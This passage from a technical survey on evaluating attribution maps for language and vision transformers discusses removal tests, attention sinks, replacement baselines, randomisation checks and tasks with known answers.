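The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and log-odds can rank methods differently. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.30 contributes 0.60 to AOPC and −1.10 to log-odds, while a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 contributes only 0.02 to AOPC but the same −1.10 to log-odds. Despite its name, the log-odds measure uses a ratio of probabilities, not odds. The true log-odds in the first example would change by −3.04.

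Papers use these names inconsistently. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines AOPC as the change in log-probability, so its best scores are the most negative. Papers can also rank tokens differently. Yuan and colleagues rank them by the absolute size of their scores, which gives the same order as the signed scores if none are negative. Contrastive maps often have negative scores, and a token with a large negative score would then be among the first removed, although removing it should raise the probability.

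### Disruption and recovery

A disruption test removes the highest-scoring tokens. A recovery test keeps only those tokens, to check whether they are enough to produce the output.

The recovery test has to start from an input with nearly everything removed. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, defines insertion as masking the selected tokens and then restoring them. If the other tokens stay in place throughout, this insertion test compares the same two inputs as the deletion test and gives the same number.

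In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the embeddings of removed tokens with zero vectors. They measured the area under the curve of the correct token's probability as more tokens were removed or kept. The table shows recovery minus disruption for completing facts (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and classifying film reviews (IMDb). Higher scores are better.

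| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient×input was clearly better than random scores only on SQuAD. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on IMDb, it did much worse than random (−18.54 against −1.18). Jantsch and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the scores was from the logit. For gradient×input, the error was 1.01 times the logit, about what it would be if the scores added up to zero. This fits the cancellation that normalisation causes in plain gradient×input.

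LTP, the paper's own method, holds the normalisation divisor fixed, and its default settings closely match AttnLRP's rules. The paper's comparison does not include AttnLRP, so the results support this family of rules more than LTP in particular.

Liu and colleagues found that gradient×input did much better than random in all six of their models. For predicting the last word of a passage with LLaMA-3.2 3B, it scored −1.12, compared with −0.23 for random attributions. Their version takes the length of the vector of products instead of summing the products, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. This difference in formula probably explains part of the disagreement, though the tasks and measures also differ.

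### How the start token can decide the result

In the three-token film review, the raw map ranks the start token first and the cleaned map ranks "slow" first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a language model gives the answer "negative" a probability of 0.90. Removing "slow" lowers the probability to 0.60, but removing the start token disrupts the model so badly that the probability falls to 0.02.

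| Map | Token removed first | Probability afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | start | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cleaned | "slow" | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The raw map does far better, but removing the start token would cause the same collapse in a favourable review. The recovery test has the same problem. If the model cannot work without its start token, keeping "slow" helps little until the start token is restored, so a map that ranks the start token first has an advantage.

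The damage done by removing the start token depends on the model. Barbero and colleagues show that removing it from Gemma 7B's input makes the attention patterns much smoother, so the remaining tokens mix in a way the model did not learn to handle. In Llama 2 7B, an ordinary word in first position usually becomes an attention sink itself, which may limit the damage.

A map that favours early tokens does not always score well. Liu and colleagues found that integrated gradients gives too much weight to the earliest tokens. Near the zero end of its path, almost all of the gradient is on those tokens, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, the method scored only −0.69 on the last-word task, well behind gradient×input. The smallest removal in that test was 5% of the tokens. If most methods rank the start token in their top 5%, even the smallest removal includes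 it for all of them, so none gains an advantage from ranking it highly.

Some experiments avoid the problem by protecting the token. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) blocks attention to all tokens except the first and the current one, so that the model keeps working fairly normally. Jantsch and colleagues never removed special tokens on Known 1000, and on SQuAD and IMDb they removed only tokens from the passage or review.

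Protecting the start token makes the test fairer but also hides the artifact. In the film review, the start token has 69% of the score in one map and none in the other, but both maps rank "slow" above "film", so they get identical results when the start token is protected. Cleaning can improve such a result only if it changes the order of the remaining tokens. The start token's share of the map therefore has to be reported separately.

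### What replaces the removed token

"Removing" a token can mean several things, and each makes a different change to the text and to a sink in first position.

| Removal | What it tests | Effect on a sink in first position |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | A shorter text | The next token moves up and may become a sink |
| Hide it from attention | A text in which no other token can read it | Other tokens lose the sink |
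| Use a zero vector | A token that supplies nothing | In Llama, no massive activation forms there |
| Use an average embedding | A token with no particular content | Depends on the model |
| Use another word | A text that says something else | A sink almost always forms again |

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens from attention because deleting them would shift the positions of all later tokens. In Llama models, whose layers have no bias terms, a first token with a zero embedding stays zero through every layer, because it can attend only to itself and each layer adds zero to it.

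Replacing a token with another word leaves most of the model's normal operation intact. If a review starts with "Slow" and the model has no start token, replacing that word removes its meaning but usually keeps the sink, because almost any word in first position develops massive activations. However, the result also depends on the new word. Replacing "slow" with "great" changes the output more than replacing it with "blue", so one should average over several replacements.

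Setting massive activations to their averages did not harm models, but using an average embedding is a different intervention. An average embedding does not correspond to a real word, and it does not guarantee average activations in later layers.

Liu and colleagues repeated their tests using padding tokens instead of zero vectors. Padding tokens normally fill unused space in a batch of texts. Their three new methods, called Scopes, score a token by the length of its gradient. Semantic Scope uses the target word's logit, Fisher Scope uses the whole predicted distribution, and Temperature Scope uses the model's confidence. The table shows the results for German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B, where more negative values are better.

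| Method | Zero vectors | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Gradient×input | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |

With zero vectors, integrated gradients was the best method and Temperature Scope was the worst apart from random scores. With padding tokens, Temperature Scope was the best and integrated gradients tied for last. Integrated gradients also uses a zero vector as its baseline, which may have helped it in the first test, although it had no such advantage on most of the other models. On the Llama and Qwen models, the Scopes mostly outperformed the older methods with either replacement.

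Padding tokens are not neutral either. In five of the six models, replacing random tokens with padding tokens did more harm than replacing them with zero vectors. Liu and colleagues avoided start and end tokens as fillers because these can become attention sinks, but Qwen uses the same token for padding and end of text.

### Controlling how much of the input remains

Some tests use the scores themselves, not just their order. A soft test of sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, scaled to between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with a zero vector. The test then measures how close the model's new next-token distribution is to the original. A matching test of comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability.

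Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. Their predictions may then stay close to the original simply because more words remain. To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

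$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.53 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. The table shows sufficiency scores on IMDb for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher scores are better. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, and value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's value vector to zero.

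| Method | Average words kept, original test | Original score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. The original test had mostly measured how many words each method kept.

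The controlled comprehensiveness test is less convincing. On SST2, random scores ranked second of nine methods on Llama and first on Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. A score above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the output more than removing all of it. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would be 0.550, slightly below attention (0.567) and value zeroing (0.568).

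Huang and Chan also ran a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original text. This is useful for sinks because other tokens cannot redistribute their attention when the sink is removed, so the test measures only what the sink supplied. Gradient-based methods had the highest average sufficiency in both versions.

Two maps can keep the same number of words but different ones. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the film review's raw map gives the start token 1, "film" 0 and "slow" 0.39. The cleaned map gives the start token 0, "film" 0.05 and "slow" 1. Raising a score of 0 or 1 to a power does not change it, so the raw map always keeps the start token and the cleaned map always removes it. If the model depends on this token, the raw map would therefore do better in the test at every value of $\pi$.

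### Why LRP disagrees with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes a single token at a time and records the change in the output:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing tokens one at a time takes one run of the model per token, so a good approximation from a single backward pass would save a lot of computation. You et al. examined why LRP often fails to approximate the results well, and they attribute this to two of AttnLRP's rules, the equal split at multiplications and the linear approximation of the softmax.

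The equal split gives the factors of 2 × 3 × 4 different scores depending on the order of multiplication, whereas leave-one-out gives each factor 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. You and colleagues tested for this order dependence in two small attention networks without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method that gives equivalent networks the same map is not necessarily accurate.

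You et al. give two reasons for blaming the softmax rule. LRP can treat the softmax's default output for zero inputs as evidence, and a linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token.

They then compared two methods on BERT, AttnLRP and LRP with fixed attention weights. They computed the leave-one-out scores by hiding tokens from attention. The last column of the table is the result of removing the lowest-scoring tokens first minus the result of removing the highest-scoring tokens first, so higher is better.

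| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | Fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | Fixed attention weights | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Fixing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation on SST but hardly changed it on IMDB. Because no relevance reaches the fixed weights, this change bypasses both suspect rules, so the comparison does not show that the softmax rule alone is responsible.

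You et al. also fixed the weights in only some layers. On SST, fixing them in the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. But on IMDB, fixing the first seven layers gave 0.30, and fixing only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The location of the error therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

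Leave-one-out was not the best method in the removal test on either dataset, and one likely reason is that words can be redundant. If a review contains both "slow" and "dull", removing either word may change little because the other remains, so both get low leave-one-out scores even if removing both would change the prediction. Long IMDB reviews probably contain more such repetition. Leave-one-out exactly measures the effect of removing a single word, but its scores are not a ground truth for word importance in general.

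The leave-one-out result also depends on what replaces the removed token's activations. In the film review, replacing each token's activations with zero gives exactly the raw map's scores, so leave-one-out has a correlation of 1 with the raw map and −0.17 with the cleaned map. Replacing them with the average gives exactly the cleaned map's scores, and the two correlations swap. Neither result shows that one map is better unless we first decide whether the map should compare activations with zero or with the average.

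### A protocol for comparing a raw and a cleaned map

1. Before looking at any results, decide what the map should explain and choose a replacement that matches it. For a map based on a second text, replace tokens with the corresponding tokens of that text. For a map of a logit difference, measure the change in that difference and not only in one probability.
2. Use the same model, texts, target, layers and backward rule for both maps. Any selection step, such as Contrast-CAT's filter, must apply to both maps or to neither.
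3. Locate the sinks in each text. Report what share of the absolute score they receive in each map, and how much the output changes when they alone are removed.
4. Run the main test with the sinks left in place, and rank only the other tokens. Run it again with the sinks included, and report both results.
5. Add two baselines, a random ranking and the raw map with the sinks' scores excluded. If the cleaned map does no better than the second baseline, the subtraction has added nothing to the ranking beyond what exclusion achieves.
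6. Remove the same number of tokens for every map, from the highest score and from the lowest, and run a recovery test too. In a soft test, match the average proportion of tokens kept.
7. Repeat the test with at least one other replacement, preferably other words drawn several times. If the order of the maps changes, report each result with its replacement instead of averaging them.
8. Compare the maps text by text and give a confidence interval for the average difference. Liu and colleagues did this for 1,000 passages per dataset. In one of their 12 comparisons, the new method had a slightly better average, but the interval included zero.

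## Controls and tasks with known answers

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed tokens. A task with a known answer avoids this problem, because people can identify the decisive part of the input beforehand and check whether the map highlights it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for instance, the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, so a good map should highlight "keys" and not "cabinet".

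### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a test from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in grammatical number. A grammar parser identified the subject, and the subject's tokens count as the correct answer. The subject is a single token in 85% to 97% of the sentences, depending on the model's vocabulary. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama received only the text before the verb.

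All maps explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus that of the other form. Arras and colleagues scored only the sentences in which the model chose the right form (92% to 97% of all sentences). The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Gradient" is the size of the derivative, not multiplied by the activation.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, fixed attention weights | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient×input | Random |
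|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 69% | 78% | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| BERT-large | – | 56% | 64% | 56% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT2-small | 87% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT2-XL | 89% | 82% | 78% | 58% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69% | 69% | 88% | 28% | 37% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 75% | 89% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

No method was best on all models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods differs between model families. Gradient×input never did much better than random on GPT-2 or Llama.

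Counting the top two tokens can credit a method even when a wrong token, such as the start token, ranks first. A second measure, the average of one divided by the subject's rank, helps detect this. Together, the two measures imply that on Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP ranked the subject first in at least two thirds of the sentences, while LRP with fixed attention weights did so in at most 38%. A high-scoring start token would produce this pattern, but the paper does not report which tokens ranked first.

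Even the best maps put most of their positive score on words other than the subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject received 39% of the positive score with AttnLRP, 29% with ALTI-Logit and 22% with fixed attention weights, compared with 13% for random scores. Some of the score on other words may be correct, since a word such as "these" also indicates a plural.

The labels can be wrong. According to Arras and colleagues, an earlier study took the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's average inverse rank on GPT2-small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

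Agreement tasks may also be too easy to show differences between some methods. *Matryoshka attribution* scores attention heads and MLPs instead of tokens, and tests how well the highest-ranked ones preserve the model's behaviour. On agreement sentences, gradient×input scored 1.10 to 1.26 (higher is better) and AttnLRP scored 1.09 to 1.25. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient×input scored 0.14 each time, while AttnLRP scored 0.72 to 1.19.

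### A password in a long text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence with an invented password in a long unrelated text and asked LLaMA-2-7B for the password. The model could not have learned the password in training, so it must have taken the answer from that sentence. A good attribution map should put nearly all of its score on the sentence, the question and the system prompt (the general instructions at the start).

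Every existing method that Zhang and colleagues tested gave more than half of its score to the unrelated text, even in the shortest prompts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did about as well as giving every token the same score. In one published heatmap, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of". The researchers conclude that the methods fail to distinguish tokens that dominate attention from tokens that affect the answer.

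This resembles the effect of attention sinks, but the test does not isolate them. LLaMA2-7B's usual sinks are the first token and the first period. In the published prompt, both belong to the system prompt, so any score on them counts as correct. A stricter version would report the sinks' share separately.

### Replacing activations inside the network

For most inputs, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but researchers can still change activations inside the network and observe how the output changes. For example, Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt with three contradictory passwords and increased the model's attention to the second one. The probability of that password rose from about 14% to 40%, and it became the model's answer.

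Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, used activation patching to compute whole attribution maps for image transformers. Their method, CAAP, runs the model on the image and on a blank white image. For each patch, it then copies the image's activations at that patch and its eight neighbours into the blank run, in the first two thirds of the layers. The patch's score is the class score from this mixed run. CAAP leaves out the last third of the layers because patch activations there increasingly mix information about the object and the background.

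Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with nine other methods on ImageNet. The faithfulness score in the table is the result of revealing the highest-scoring pixels minus the result of deleting them. The pointing score is the share of images in which the map's highest point is on the object.

| Model | Faithfulness, CAAP | Faithfulness, best other | Pointing, CAAP | Pointing, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
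| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73% | 53% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74% | 56% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41% | 45% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 83% | 70% |

Patching is a useful check on cleaned maps because copying an activation that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so constants cancel without a linear approximation. High-norm patches are an exception because their positions vary between images, and copying one from the background may raise the class score if it contains information about the whole image. This could partly explain CAAP's lower pointing score on DINOv2, though the difference from the best other method is within the margin of error.

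A patching score measures only whether a small region's activations are enough to raise the class score in an otherwise blank image, not whether the model needs that region in the original. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully capture interactions between patches. Copying a single patch gave worse results than copying it with its neighbours, but including the neighbours makes the map less precise.

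### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced a control that compares a trained network's maps before and after its weights are randomised. A map that hardly changes cannot be explaining what the network learned. This control needs neither a known answer nor a replacement. In the main version, they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output. In a companion test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

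Randomizing the weights substantially changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but not those from guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. With gradient×input, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, because multiplying by the input copies the image's structure into the map, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

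Recent randomization tests on transformers also give mixed results. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), example maps from DeiT-small broke down as the attention layers were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measured correlations for a model designed to be interpretable, and these levelled off once the classification layer was randomized.

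*Playing the network backward* randomised all of ViT-B/16. Maps from αβ-LRP, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. Yet the paths relevance took back through the network differed about as much as those in two unrelated random networks, so the final maps showed little of the change.

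The similarity measure also matters, because cosine similarity is always high for nearly uniform positive maps, even when they rank patches differently. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) compared maps from small medical image models before and after conversion to lower numerical precision. The average cosine similarity was 0.99996, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by 96.9%.

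Sarpong and Commey describe randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests are particularly weak at detecting constant activations, because massive activations develop during training and randomising the weights removes them. A raw map that consists mostly of the start token's score could therefore change completely and pass the test.

### Controls aimed at constant activations

A more direct control correlates the maps of unrelated inputs before and after cleaning. In the three-token example, the reviews "film slow" and "film great" have raw scores of (5.00, 0.15, 2.05) and (5.00, 0.15, −1.95). Their cosine similarity is 0.72, although "slow" and "great" have opposite effects. After subtracting the average activations, the scores are (0, 0.10, 2.00) and (0, 0.10, −2.00), and the similarity falls to −0.995.

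For contrastive maps of transformers, this control is only a proposal. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a related test that shuffles the pixels of 32 pet photographs and measures how much vision transformers' maps change. Scores that come from input-invariant activations should change little after the shuffling.

A low correlation alone does not validate the maps, since maps of random noise are also uncorrelated. Some similarity is legitimate, for example when every prompt ends with the same question. The control can also reveal a fault in the cleaning. Subtracting the same reference text from every map introduces that text's own evidence into all of them, which can make unrelated maps more alike.

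Swapping the reference measures this contribution directly. For two references $r_1$ and $r_2$, the difference between the scores is

$$g\,(a-r_1)-g\,(a-r_2)=g\,(r_2-r_1)$$

The activation $a$ cancels, so the change in score comes only from the references, weighted by the derivative. In the film review, the score of "slow" ranged from 0 to 4.00 depending on the reference. It would be useful to report the spread of each token's score over many references of the same kind. If the spread is as large as the score, the map reflects the choice of reference as much as the input.

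Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the reference used to explain an image network and found that the maps differed visibly. Two later experiments measured the effect on faithfulness scores rather than on the maps. Contrast-CAT's AOPC fell sharply with references from the same class, while Izadi and colleagues found that CAAP's faithfulness barely changed when they replaced the white image with a black, average, noisy or blurred one. Measuring how much individual attribution scores change with the reference in contrastive maps of transformers has been proposed but not yet done.

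The third control is to add a constant of known size. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They added a constant to every input of the second network and adjusted its biases to cancel the constant, so both networks had the same outputs and gradients. Gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline still gave different maps for the two networks.

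Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was an image filled with the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the inputs. It failed when the planted constant was a checkerboard, which then appeared in the map. A baseline that matches a uniform shift may therefore not match a patterned one, but the average of the data at each pixel would have matched both.

A version for transformers, also a proposal, could add 100 to one activation and subtract 100 wherever the network next uses it. The table uses a hypothetical activation that is 2 for the input and 0.5 for a second text. The derivatives of the two outputs with respect to it are 0.5 and 0.4.

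| Score | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient×input | 1.00 | 51.00 |
| Minus the second text's activation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference between the two outputs | 0.20 | 10.20 |

Subtracting the second text removes the constant exactly. Comparing the outputs would remove it only if both derivatives were equal. The test is even simpler for TAM, because the model never uses the final vectors of the image patches. One can add any constant to them without changing the output, then check whether the constant appears in the cleaned map.

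### Why a cleaner map can be less faithful

An attribution map can look cleaner because it is missing evidence the model used. For example, a model may recognise a cow partly from the grass around it. If the reference image also shows grass, subtraction removes the grass from the map. The map then fits the cow's outline better but explains the prediction less completely. Smoothing can also erase a small object that affected the output.

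*Playing the network backward* reports this trade-off on ViT-B/16. "Overlap" measures how much of the score lies on the object. The removal score is the area under the curve as the first 20% of pixels change, so lower is better.

| Map | Overlap | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-LRP | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| αβ-LRP, averaged over 50 transformed copies of the image | 0.520 | 7.72 |
| αβ-LRP, modified and tuned for overlap | 0.711 | 7.48 |
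| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |

Averaging removes grid patterns caused by dividing the image into patches, and tuning concentrates the score on fewer patches. Both changes improved the overlap but made the map less faithful on this test. AttnLRP beat plain αβ-LRP on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But overlap cannot substitute for a test of faithfulness. On DeiT3, for example, CAAP's highest point was on the object in 83% of images, compared with 39% for a LibraGrad map with a better faithfulness score.

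Plausibility measures are still useful in text generation because, as Li and colleagues argued, covering part of an image can change the whole caption. A removal test can hold the caption fixed, but the model then scores text it might not have generated for the altered image, and the test needs many model runs for every word. An outline of the object can be drawn once and used for every method, with no further model runs. It also does not depend on how the model responds to deletion, so it gives no automatic advantage to a method that selects its maps by deletion.

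Agreement between an attribution map and human judgment is stronger evidence that the map is right when only one part of the input could have given the model its answer. If a prompt contains an invented password, for example, the model can get it only from the sentence that states it, so a map that misses this sentence is wrong. But when a model captions an image, it may produce the word "fork" because of the fork itself, the plate beside it or earlier words in the caption, so a map that highlights the plate may be right even if people would point to the fork.
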